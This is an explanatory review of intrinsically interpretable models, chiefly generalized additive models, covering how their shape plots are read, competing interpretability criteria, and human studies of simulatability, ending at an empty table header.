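# Judging whether a model is intrinsically interpretable: the proposed criteria and the inspection of additive models' plots

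## Intrinsically interpretable models and how an additive model is read from its plots

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a number, such as the price a house will fetch or the probability that a borrower will default. Computers fit these formulas, which can be very short or very long, to records of past cases. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce a screening score for sleep apnea that a doctor can add up without a computer: 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for hypertension, up to 4 for a high body mass index, and minus 6 for women. Large neural networks, by contrast, perform millions of arithmetic steps that nobody can follow. Rudin and colleagues call a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret.

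People who want to know how a model makes its predictions have two options. They can keep the black box and apply a second method to it after training, which gives a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, and uses that model as the explanation. Or they can restrict the model's form before training so that people can read its structure directly. Researchers call such a model intrinsically interpretable (also "transparent", "glassbox" or "inherently interpretable"). Linear regression and small decision trees are familiar examples.

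A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin and colleagues argue that it must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the black box on every case would make the black box unnecessary. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that race was important in COMPAS too. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion did not follow. A model that people can read directly avoids this risk, but there is dispute over whether people can in fact read the family of models described next.

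### The generalized additive model

In linear regression each feature (an input, such as age) has a single coefficient. If the coefficient for age is 0.02, every extra year adds 0.02 to the prediction, from 20 to 21 and equally from 70 to 71. Many real relationships bend. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight line with a curve of unspecified shape and kept the addition. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

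g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features of one case, and E[y] is the model's prediction, the expected value of the outcome y given those features. The constant β₀ is the intercept. Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns that feature's contribution to the sum on the right. That sum is the score, and the link function g is a fixed transformation that connects the score with the prediction.

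When the outcome is a quantity such as a price, g usually does nothing and the score is the prediction. A yes-or-no outcome needs more care, because a sum of curves can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The usual link is then the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of one half means even odds and a score of 0. To go from a score s back to a probability, one computes

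p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

so a score of −1 is a probability of about 0.27, +1 is 0.73 and +2 is 0.88. (Several papers on GAMs give the logistic function as the link. Strictly, the logistic function is this way back, the inverse of the link.)

A shape plot graphs one shape function, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the score on the vertical axis. The contribution is in the units of the score, which may be dollars in a model of house prices and are log-odds in a classification model. In a classification model, a height of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean a probability of 80% or a gain of 80 percentage points.

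The height of each curve must also be set by convention, because the data do not determine it. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that, with two features, adding any constant to the first curve and subtracting it from the second leaves every prediction unchanged. The standard remedy is centring, in which the software subtracts each curve's average over the training data and adds that average to the intercept. Zero on the vertical axis then marks the feature's average contribution over the training data. As *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) explains, a positive value raises the probability above the baseline and a negative value lowers it.

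"Age 50 contributes +0.8" is therefore a comparison with the ages in the training data. Refitting the model on an older population will lower the same curve, even though nothing about being 50 has changed. The difference between two points on one curve is safer to quote, because moving the whole curve up or down doesn't change it.

### One prediction by hand

A standard test case in this literature uses 1994 US census data on about 30,000 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a GAM makes this prediction from age, weekly working hours and capital gains. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The intercept is −1.0. For a person who is 50, works 45 hours a week and has no capital gains, we read the height of each curve at those values. The last column does the same for a person who is 30 and otherwise identical.

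| Term | Aged 50 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Age | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 45 hours a week | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| No capital gain | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Score (log-odds) | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Probability of earning over $50,000 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Only the age row changes, since none of the other curves depends on age. Because the model is additive, moving from 50 to 30 lowers everyone's score by 1.0, whatever their hours or investments.

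How much a step along the age curve lowers a person's probability depends on the rest of their score. If both people had a large capital gain, so that the capital gain curve contributed +2.5 instead of −0.4, their scores would be 2.6 and 1.6, and their probabilities 0.93 and 0.83. The same step in age would then lower the probability by 10 percentage points instead of 21, because the logistic function is steep near a probability of one half and flattens towards 0 and 1.

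The flattening can affect the decision made about a person. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, imagine a lender that treats any risk of 0.5 or more as high. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that a one-unit increase in some feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by five. With that increase, Alice's risk rises to 0.357, which is still low, while Bob's rises to 0.625, which is high. The explanation is true, but neither of them could tell the outcome from it without converting the log-odds to a probability.

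### Why the plots count as the model

Anyone with the three plots and the intercept can calculate the model's predictions for the people in the table, up to the accuracy of reading a graph. Agarwal and colleagues call such graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, and *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) makes the same point about GAMs in general.

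*EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML, makes the claim easy to check with a toy example of one kind of GAM. The model has two features, a country and a number, and is trained on three cases. After training, the computer stores an intercept of 450 and a small table for each feature, and the plots show the values in these tables. The first table gives +84.55 for Fiji and −42.28 for Peru. The second gives +42.28 for numbers below 7.5, +15.45 for numbers from 7.5 up to 8.5, and −57.72 for numbers from 8.5 upwards. To predict for Fiji and 8.0, the program adds 450, 84.55 and 15.45 and returns 550. The example also shows centring. Two of the training cases are from Peru and one is from Fiji, so the three country contributions cancel, as do the three number contributions.

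A partial dependence plot, a common post-hoc tool for black boxes, resembles a GAM's plot, with a feature along the bottom and a curve above it, but the curve shows an average. To draw one, the software sets the feature to some value for every case in the data, averages the black box's predictions, and repeats this for the next value. The average can hide differences between cases. If longer hours raise the prediction for half the population and lower it equally for the other half, the curve is flat and hours appear not to matter. In a GAM with one curve per feature, longer hours have the same effect on everyone's score, so the curve cannot hide such differences, but the model also cannot represent them if they are real. Many GAMs therefore include some terms that depend on two features at once. The software draws these as heat maps, and anyone working out a prediction by hand has to add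 their values too.

The plots are exact descriptions of the model only. The age curve in the formula rises between 30 and 50, but actual incomes may or may not follow that pattern.

### How different methods draw the curves

The equation does not specify the form of the shape functions, and researchers have used quite different methods to fit them. Knowing the method helps when reading the plots, because it affects how they look.

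The oldest GAMs have smooth curves. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated each curve with a scatterplot smoother, which estimates the height at each point from the data nearby; a wider neighbourhood gives a smoother curve. Later work mostly uses splines, which are short polynomial pieces that join without a break. With several features, the classic procedure is backfitting, which fits one feature's curve to whatever the other curves leave unexplained, moves on to the next feature, and keeps cycling through them.

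The model in the Fiji example is an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes how it is trained. The algorithm takes one feature at a time and fits a very small decision tree to the remaining error. For example, a tree that splits age at 35 is a step, with one value below 35 and another above. The algorithm adds a small fraction of that step to the age curve, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. The fractions are small so that the order of the features does not matter. The steps add up to the staircase shown in the plot. The curve is flat between steps, so in the toy model above, 7.6 and 8.4 get exactly the same contribution.

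A neural additive model, or NAM, gives each feature a small neural network and adds up the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues found that networks with standard units (ReLUs) produce fairly smooth curves, but they wanted to fit the sharp jumps they believed occur in real medical data. They designed a unit whose slope depends exponentially on its weight, which makes steep changes easy to fit. They tested it on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced points, each with a probability drawn at random, so the correct curve jumps without any pattern. The standard network smoothed over the jumps, while the new one followed them much more closely. Because the new unit can also fit noise, the paper recommends strong regularization, meaning penalties during training that constrain the curves.

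GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) also uses one small network per feature, plus one for each selected pair of features. Training has three stages. The first trains the single-feature networks and discards those that contribute little, the second does the same for the pairs, and the third trains the remaining networks together. Its curves are continuous. With ReLU units they consist of straight segments that meet at corners, and with other standard units they are smoother.

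*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) fitted all four models to the census data. The spline model, the EBM and GAMI-Net produced roughly similar plots for age, though the EBM's staircase had small peaks that the two smooth curves lacked. The NAM, left on its default settings, overfitted so badly that its plots were too jagged to make sense of. All of the plots, including the NAM's unreadable ones, were exact pictures of their models.

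### Why the label needs a test

The arithmetic above shows that a GAM's plots are the model, but not that people can read them. The usual argument that people can understand a GAM, and that it is therefore transparent, relies on both claims, yet papers tend to call a GAM transparent based on its equation alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that additivity can serve as a "seal of interpretability", and Rudin and colleagues, who strongly advocate interpretable models, concede that a model can satisfy its designers' chosen constraints and still not be interpretable enough to use.

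The second step can fail when a model has too many terms. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell trained an EBM with default settings on insurance records with 85 features and got 162 terms, 77 of them for pairs of features. Each term has an exact plot, but few people will study 162 plots, and Greenwell, who wrote the package, says that an EBM with hundreds of terms becomes much less transparent. The step can also fail when the features are hard to understand, because even an exact curve explains very little if nobody knows what its input represents. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are.

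People can struggle to work out what even a small model with sensible features does. Dervovic and colleagues gave 36 people tasks with small additive models. Skilled participants could not reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does, even with all its coefficients in front of them. Logistic regression is the simplest GAM for yes-or-no outcomes because all its shape functions are straight lines.

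## What the proposed criteria are, and whether they describe the model or its reader

Dervovic and colleagues' experiment is evidence against calling logistic regression interpretable if people must be able to work with an interpretable model's formula, but not if the formula only has to be simple. Most published lists of criteria include both kinds of requirement without separating them.

### Three meanings of transparency

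Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and set out three properties it could refer to. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might describe patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs don't meet this criterion, even if their formulas are short. Algorithmic transparency applies to training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear regression arrives at a single solution, even on previously unseen datasets, but at the time they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

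These properties can conflict. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a neural network's accuracy, so it keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. Decomposability can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination looks easy to interpret, but its sign may depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable as families, because a large enough model of any of these types is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

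Later authors kept the three names but changed the meaning of one of them, algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand how the trained model produces its output. A model that finds the most similar past case and copies its label meets this definition because its procedure is clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully examined. Taken literally, that includes any neural network with published weights, since anyone can inspect every multiplication. A neural additive model therefore meets this definition too. It does not clearly meet Lipton's, because its shape functions are neural networks and there is no proof that training them leads to a single solution, although its plots are as exact as those of a linear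 regression.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can multiply three inputs by three weights and add the results without knowing what the inputs stand for or how a computer found the weights.

### Descriptive accuracy, audience and domain

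Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, give a different list of properties that designers can build into a model. Sparsity means few non-zero parameters. Simulatability is much as in Lipton, except that the person simulating the model must be the one "for whom the interpretation is intended". Modularity means that people can interpret a meaningful portion of the prediction process independently of the rest. They class generalized additive models (GAMs) as modular, and they consider modular models harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones. A GAM can also be sparse, but additivity alone qualifies it only as modular.

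Two of the criteria the same paper proposes for judging an interpretation are descriptive accuracy, the degree to which it captures what the model has learned, and relevancy, whether it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. The plots of a GAM are the model, so their descriptive accuracy is as high as it can be, but their relevancy still depends on the audience and the problem. Murdoch and colleagues point out that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. A set of shape plots could serve the statistician well and be useless to the patient, even though its descriptive accuracy is the same for both.

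Rudin and colleagues build the variation between fields into their definition. For them an interpretable model obeys "a domain-specific set of constraints" that make it, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training then becomes the problem

minimise: average error + C × interpretability penalty, subject to interpretability constraints

The penalty might increase with each extra feature, and a constraint might prevent the predicted risk from falling as blood pressure rises. The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. Rudin and colleagues usually want sparsity for tables of data but not for photographs, since hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels. They think a complete list of interpretability metrics is no more achievable than one of performance metrics, and they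 expect designers to revise their definition of interpretability with experts in the field, sometimes more than once.

The formula shows why revision is needed. A computer has to evaluate the penalty during training, so the penalty can only count features of the model, such as its terms. The designer finds out only later, if at all, whether a smaller count helped any reader.

### What a star measures

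Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, turned constraints of this kind into a rating system. Both worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, and American regulators expect banks to show that their models are conceptually sound. Five of their eight characteristics are additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness and monotonicity. Visualizability is whether people can plot the effects of the features directly. Projection is whether and how the model merges several features into one artificial feature, and segmentation is whether and how it splits the cases into groups that it treats differently. A model gets one to four stars for each characteristic, once locally (around a single case) and once globally (over the whole dataset). These are their ratings for GAMI-Net, the additive neural network that they had helped to design:

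| Characteristic | Local stars | Global stars |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | 3 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 3 | 3 |
| Linearity | 1 or 4 | 1 |
| Smoothness | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity | 2 | 2 |
| Visualizability | 4 | 3 |
| Projection | not applicable | not applicable |
| Segmentation | not applicable | not applicable |
| Overall interpretability | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Four stars mean that the model satisfies the constraint automatically, three that a designer can easily impose it, two that a designer can impose it roughly, and one that the model cannot satisfy it. The stars therefore rate how easily a designer can impose a constraint on a family of models, not whether a particular fitted model satisfies it. A GAMI-Net with five terms and one with eighty get the same three stars for sparsity, because the designer could have made either sparse.

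The local rating for linearity is four stars if the small networks use ReLU units, which give straight segments, and one star if they use other units. It is far from clear that a line with corners is enough easier to read than a smooth one to justify a three-star difference.

The stars mean something different in the bottom row, where four stand for nearly perfect interpretability and one for really poor interpretability. Sudjianto and Zhang give no rule for deriving these overall ratings from the rows above, and GAMI-Net's global ratings average less than the 3.5 stars it receives overall. They also give GAMs in general 3.5 stars, and they give decision trees 4 locally and 2.5 globally. Generalized linear models get 4 in both columns, and they include logistic regression, the model that Dervovic and colleagues' participants could not reproduce.

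### Which criteria need a reader

The criteria on these lists call for different kinds of evidence:

| What settles the question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The formula or the training procedure | Additivity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity, number of terms, number of features in each interaction, Lipton's algorithmic transparency |
| How people perform with the model | Simulatability, intuitive meaning of the parts |
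| The needs and knowledge of a named audience | Relevancy, meaningful features, domain-specific constraints |

Some criteria fit more than one row. For a GAM, decomposability is partly a property of the formula, because the equation guarantees that each feature's contribution is separate. But *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured decomposability by whether people correctly answered questions about how a formula behaves when one of its variables changes within an interval. The paper notes that there is no established way to measure decomposability. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the decomposability of the same GAM, one by reading its equation and the other by scoring people's answers, without either making a mistake.

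Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of tests, which roughly follows the same division. In a functionally grounded test, researchers use a formal definition as a proxy and need no participants. In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified version of the task. In one such experiment, online workers who were not experts on the texts used explanations to choose between text classifiers. In an application-grounded test, experts do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and researchers compare their performance with a baseline. Marcinkevičs and Vogt think that experiments with experts give the strongest evidence and that proxies are best suited to early feasibility studies.

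### From a constraint to the label

With the criteria sorted in this way, it is easier to see how much an author has to assume in order to call a GAM interpretable. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. The model satisfies a constraint, such as additivity.
2. People understand models that satisfy the constraint more easily than models that do not.
3. They understand this model well enough for what they need to do with it.

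The claim about the constraint is usually safe because anyone can check it on the equation, but the comparison between models needs more care. In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study, Räz (2024) looked for a mathematical property that could support such a comparison in general. He started with linear models and small decision trees, which statisticians commonly consider readable. A small tree is typically not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone, so none of these properties is necessary for a model to be readable. The only functions that are both linear models and trees are constants, which predict the same number for everyone.

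Räz's explanation is that people understand the two families in different ways. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. People have to understand a tree from the top down, because they can't infer its prediction in one region from its prediction in another. With a GAM, people first see from the form of the equation alone that the contributions are separate, and then study each contribution in its plot. This second step depends on the shapes of the curves, which additivity does not restrict.

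On this account, readability also falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the curves get more complicated, and as interactions involve more features in more complicated ways. There is no fixed way to weigh these factors against each other. Räz compares GAMs with MARS, a regression method that builds its predictions from straight pieces and their products. MARS allows interactions but keeps their shapes simple, while a GAM forbids interactions and allows almost any curve, so neither is more readable in every respect. Comparisons like the one in the second premise therefore hold at best when the two models are otherwise equal, which they seldom are. For example, an additive model may have 160 terms while the tree it is compared with has six leaves.

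The third premise sets a threshold. Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree and doubts that anyone can justify a general cut-off, since that would first require a single scale. Lipton called the concept ill-defined for related reasons. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability with mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, yet mathematicians can check each proof by clear standards. The comparison works if people can check an interpretation as reliably as they can check a proof. Räz's cases come from a statistics textbook and involve no experiments with readers, and the paper sets the link function aside. With a logit link, the easy inference from one point to every other point holds for the score but fails for the probability, as in the example of Alice and Bob's loan risks.

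### A formal property, given a reader

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to separate facts about the model from facts about its reader. They describe a user, then derive from that description a mathematical test that a program can run on the model. The user has a vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for calculation. Suppose the model recognises apples and the user's concepts are "round" and "size". The model's concepts must match the user's, so if the user judges an enlarged apple to be bigger, the model's score for size must rise too. The prediction must depend only on these concepts, so it must stay the same when the background changes but roundness and size do not. Finally, the model may combine the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about.

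Each of these premises becomes a condition on how the model responds to some transformation, which they call a symmetry. For a user who can reason only about straight lines, the last condition is

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every value c of the concept and every step δ. In words, the prediction at any point is the average of the predictions at equal distances on either side. The function f(c) = c passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the average comes out as c² + δ².

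Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, how interpretable a model is becomes "a formal property" that researchers can measure without a user study. But they recommend studying people to choose the premises, because that choice depends on the users. They compare this with geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates produces a different but equally consistent geometry.

For additive models, the verdict then depends almost entirely on what the user is assumed to be able to reason about. If users can handle only straight lines, any GAM with a bend in one of its curves fails. If they can handle any sum of one-feature curves, every GAM passes that condition, including Zschech and colleagues' neural additive model, whose curves are too jagged to read. Both verdicts follow from their premises, so the dispute over whether people can read a GAM's plots is now about which premise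 describes those people, and no derivation can settle that. Even for logistic regression, the verdict depends on whether the user wants to know the score or the probability. The score passes the averaging test, but the probability fails it because it is a curved function of the score.

Barbiero and colleagues themselves are stricter. In their comparison of methods, logistic regression, decision trees and neural additive models fail all three conditions. These models rely on their inputs being concepts that the user already shares, but nothing in their architecture ensures this. The other two conditions refer to the shared concepts, so the models fail those as well. This verdict is sensible for a model whose inputs are pixels, but it seems harsh for inputs such as age and weekly working hours, which plausibly mean the same thing to the user as they do in the model. A model can still be readable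 without a built-in guarantee that its concepts are shared. Logistic regression gets four stars from Sudjianto and Zhang but fails every condition here, and neither assessment involved consulting readers.

Passing a formal condition doesn't make a model easy to inspect either. The same team tested Steerling-8B, a language model trained to route much of its prediction through about 33,000 labelled concepts. They measured how far it violated the condition that predictions depend only on the concepts, on a scale from 0 (no violation) to 1 (the maximum). The violation fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active concepts. They add that 500 concepts are still difficult for a person to inspect. When they masked all but 16 concepts at a time, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but became less accurate.

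Marcinkevičs and Vogt take the more common view that interpretability depends on the field and on the person who receives the interpretation, and that an all-purpose definition may be infeasible or unnecessary. The formal theory also makes interpretability relative to a user, but the two disagree over what remains to be tested once that user has been described. Barbiero and colleagues assume an ideal user who always applies the permitted operations correctly. Real readers may understand a straight line and still make mistakes when they combine several of them and convert the total. A formal proof can show that a model stays within its users' presumed abilities, but researchers have to give people the model and a task to find out whether those abilities suffice in practice.

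### Predicting the effect of a change

Nobody can work through a language model with billions of parameters by hand, so its developers need criteria that don't rely on a short formula. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, who built Steerling-8B at the company Guide Labs, define inherent interpretability by what an explanation can predict. Their explanations attribute an output to parts of the input or to concepts. The variables cited in the explanation must take part in computing the output, a condition they call nativeness. Agreement is the central condition. Before anyone intervenes on the model, say by suppressing a concept, the explanation must yield a prediction of how the output will change. Researchers then make the intervention, run the model and compare:

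|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance set in advance. Validity requires that the intervention be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Hiding a word is valid for Steerling-8B because its training hid words all the time. In many other models the same intervention produces an input unlike anything in training, and the response may reflect nothing more than that strangeness.

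The definition's last two conditions are that people have accurate descriptions of the variables and that the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

The additive model in the earlier table passes the agreement test exactly. The age curve predicts that going from 50 to 30 lowers the score by 1.0, and it does, so ξ can be zero. This result is expected because Steerling-8B uses the same arithmetic at its last step, where it scores each possible next word by adding contributions from concepts and a remainder. Before that step, Steerling-8B uses a large neural network to work out how strongly each concept is present, whereas a GAM turns each feature into its contribution with a curve that anyone can draw. Madsen and colleagues state that they offer a guarantee for particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole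 model.

Validity is a useful addition to the structural lists. A shape function may return a contribution for an age of 110 even if nobody in the training data was over 90, and checking for additivity, sparsity and smoothness would not reveal this. Agreement is less useful for judging readability, since a computer produces both of the numbers being compared, and the jagged neural additive model would pass the agreement test with ξ = 0.

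People rely on descriptions of the variables to understand a model, and these can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone lowers the variable, but a person who trusts the label will misunderstand why. A shape plot can mislead in the same way if its feature stands in for something that the horizontal axis label doesn't mention.

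### Readable models that their owners withhold

Most of this literature uses "transparent" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably, but *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) distinguishes them. In that paper, a model is interpretable if it can provide a completely faithful reason for each decision, and transparent if outsiders can see the whole model or reconstruct it from a few queries. Lenders have a motive for wanting interpretability without transparency, because American law entitles refused applicants to a specific explanation, but a model that competitors can copy loses its commercial value. Zhong and colleagues worry that firms will stay with black boxes and unfaithful explanations if interpretable models must also be transparent.

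Their solution works on models made of if-then rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old who earns less than that might receive the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or less". They count this as faithful, because the lender could split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20 without changing any decisions. The age condition hides that the lender also refuses older people with the same income. Their algorithm adds a limited number of such conditions, chosen so that the explanation covers as few of the other refused cases as possible.

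The applicant may well conclude that being 21 would have helped, although it would not have. Zhong and colleagues attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. This makes the explanation formally correct but doesn't tell the applicant which changes would matter. Under Madsen and colleagues' agreement test, anyone who used the explanation to predict the effect of age would wrongly predict a change.

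The distinction also conflicts with Rudin and colleagues' earlier definition of a black box, which included any formula that its owner keeps secret. Under that definition, a short list of rules that a lender keeps secret is a black box, but the 2025 paper counts it as an interpretable model. The distinction matters for GAMs. Zhong and colleagues report that sparse additive models with step-shaped curves are the most common models in financial risk scoring and convert efficiently into if-then rules. A lender could therefore use a small GAM that its analysts read easily and send every refused applicant a reason that is true of the model, without showing any applicant a shape plot.

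## Simulatability: whether a reader can work out the model's output

One way to test whether the lender's analysts understand the model is to pick an applicant, have them work out the prediction by hand from the full set of shape plots, and compare their answer with the computer's. This tests simulatability, which by Lipton's definition requires a person to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each part make sense on its own, with no time limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* explicitly counts shape functions among these parts.

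Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, roughly the difference between a minute and a day.

### Models that meet one criterion and fail the other

| Model | Work for one prediction | Simulatable? | Decomposable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with 100 curves | 100 readings and a long sum | Hardly | Yes, if the features mean something |
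| Linear model with 5,000 weights | Up to 5,000 multiplications | Only if most inputs are zero | Yes, if the features mean something |
| Decision tree of depth 3 | At most 3 comparisons | Yes | Yes, if the features mean something |
| Neural network with 2 inputs and 6 hidden units | 18 multiplications, plus additions | With a calculator | No |

Each curve in the GAM may be clear, but at ten seconds a reading, one prediction takes about 17 minutes, and the errors add up. If each reading is typically off by 0.05 and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 0.5. In a classification model, that is enough to change a probability of 0.50 to 0.62.

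A reader may be able to work out a linear model's output even when the model has thousands of weights. Suppose it sorts emails and has one weight for each of 5,000 words. For an email with 40 different words, the reader needs only 40 of the weights, since the other inputs are zero. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the length of the calculation for one case. The difference can be very large for trees. A full tree of depth 20 has over a million leaves, yet each case passes through only 20 comparisons. With a GAM, the reader has to add up a height from every curve for every case.

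A tree of depth 3 is about as simulatable as a model can be. But if it splits on "component 7" of some statistical summary, anyone can follow it to the right leaf without knowing what the prediction depends on. The small neural network has the same problem internally, because a patient person can do the 18 multiplications but nobody can say what the hidden units stand for.

### Inference equivariance

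Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that shares its first author with *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give simulatability a mathematical form that they call inference equivariance. It has three ingredients: the model m, the reader's mental model h (the rule by which the reader predicts outputs), and a translation τ, which maps the model's inputs and outputs to terms that the reader uses. The reader can simulate the model if some h within the reader's repertoire satisfies

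h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

The condition holds when a reader who translates the input and then predicts (the left side) gets the same answer as one who translates the model's prediction (the right side). An earlier paper, *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), writes the condition as "translate, then query" = "query, then translate".

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model of coloured digits, where X₁ translates to "is it a one?", X₂ to "is it red?" and Y to "is it even?".

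| Digit | X₁ | X₂ | Model's probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the model receives (0, 0) and returns Y = 1, which translates as "even". The reader instead translates the input first, as "not a one, not red", then applies the rule "even unless it is a one" and also arrives at "even". The same rule matches the model on the other two rows.

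The table has no row for a red 1, and this gap shows why the condition has to cover every input. The rule "even unless it is a one that isn't red" also matches all three rows, but the two rules give different outputs for a red 1. A reader who has seen only these three cases cannot tell which rule the model follows.

A reader can also predict the model's outputs correctly while holding a false belief. If someone swaps the labels, the reader takes X₁ to mean "red" and X₂ to mean "one". The rule "even unless it is red" then predicts every row correctly, and the reader concludes that colour decides whether a number is even. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)", and add further conditions on the translation and on the model's structure.

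Checking every input is usually impossible. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to check, though the paper greatly overstates the number by comparing it with the atoms in the observable universe. Additivity reduces how much the reader has to know. A GAM with ten features that each take ten values has ten billion possible inputs but only 100 curve heights. A reader who knows those heights and the intercept, adds the contributions and applies the same link function will match the model on all ten billion inputs. Decomposability can therefore make a GAM simulatable, provided the reader can manage the sum.

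A reader may also know only part of a model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a model partially interpretable if the condition holds for only some inputs, which seems closer to what most readers achieve. However, the condition sets no time limit, and it requires only that a suitable mental model exist, not that a reader can find it.

### Experiments with people

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Some researchers measure how far people's estimates fall from the model's output, and others count correct answers.

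Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured simulatability by the distance between a participant's guess of the model's prediction and the prediction itself. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the first two, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it.

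People who saw the two-feature formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, made the smallest errors, while those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, worse than people who saw no formula. Eight multiplications and a sum would count as simulatable on almost any reading of Lipton's definition, yet displaying them seems to have hindered people. In a pilot study, people who had used the two-feature formula gave price estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had memorised the coefficients.

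Participants who could simulate the model better did not use it better. Those with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added to the price for every bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared when participants made their own estimate first, and also when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed errors to information overload, which fits both results.

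Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked each of 1,000 people to work out a yes-or-no prediction from a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. The tree was a diagram, and the other two models were worksheets with blanks for each product and sum. Participants then saw the same case with one input changed and had to give the new answer, this time without the blanks.

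| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
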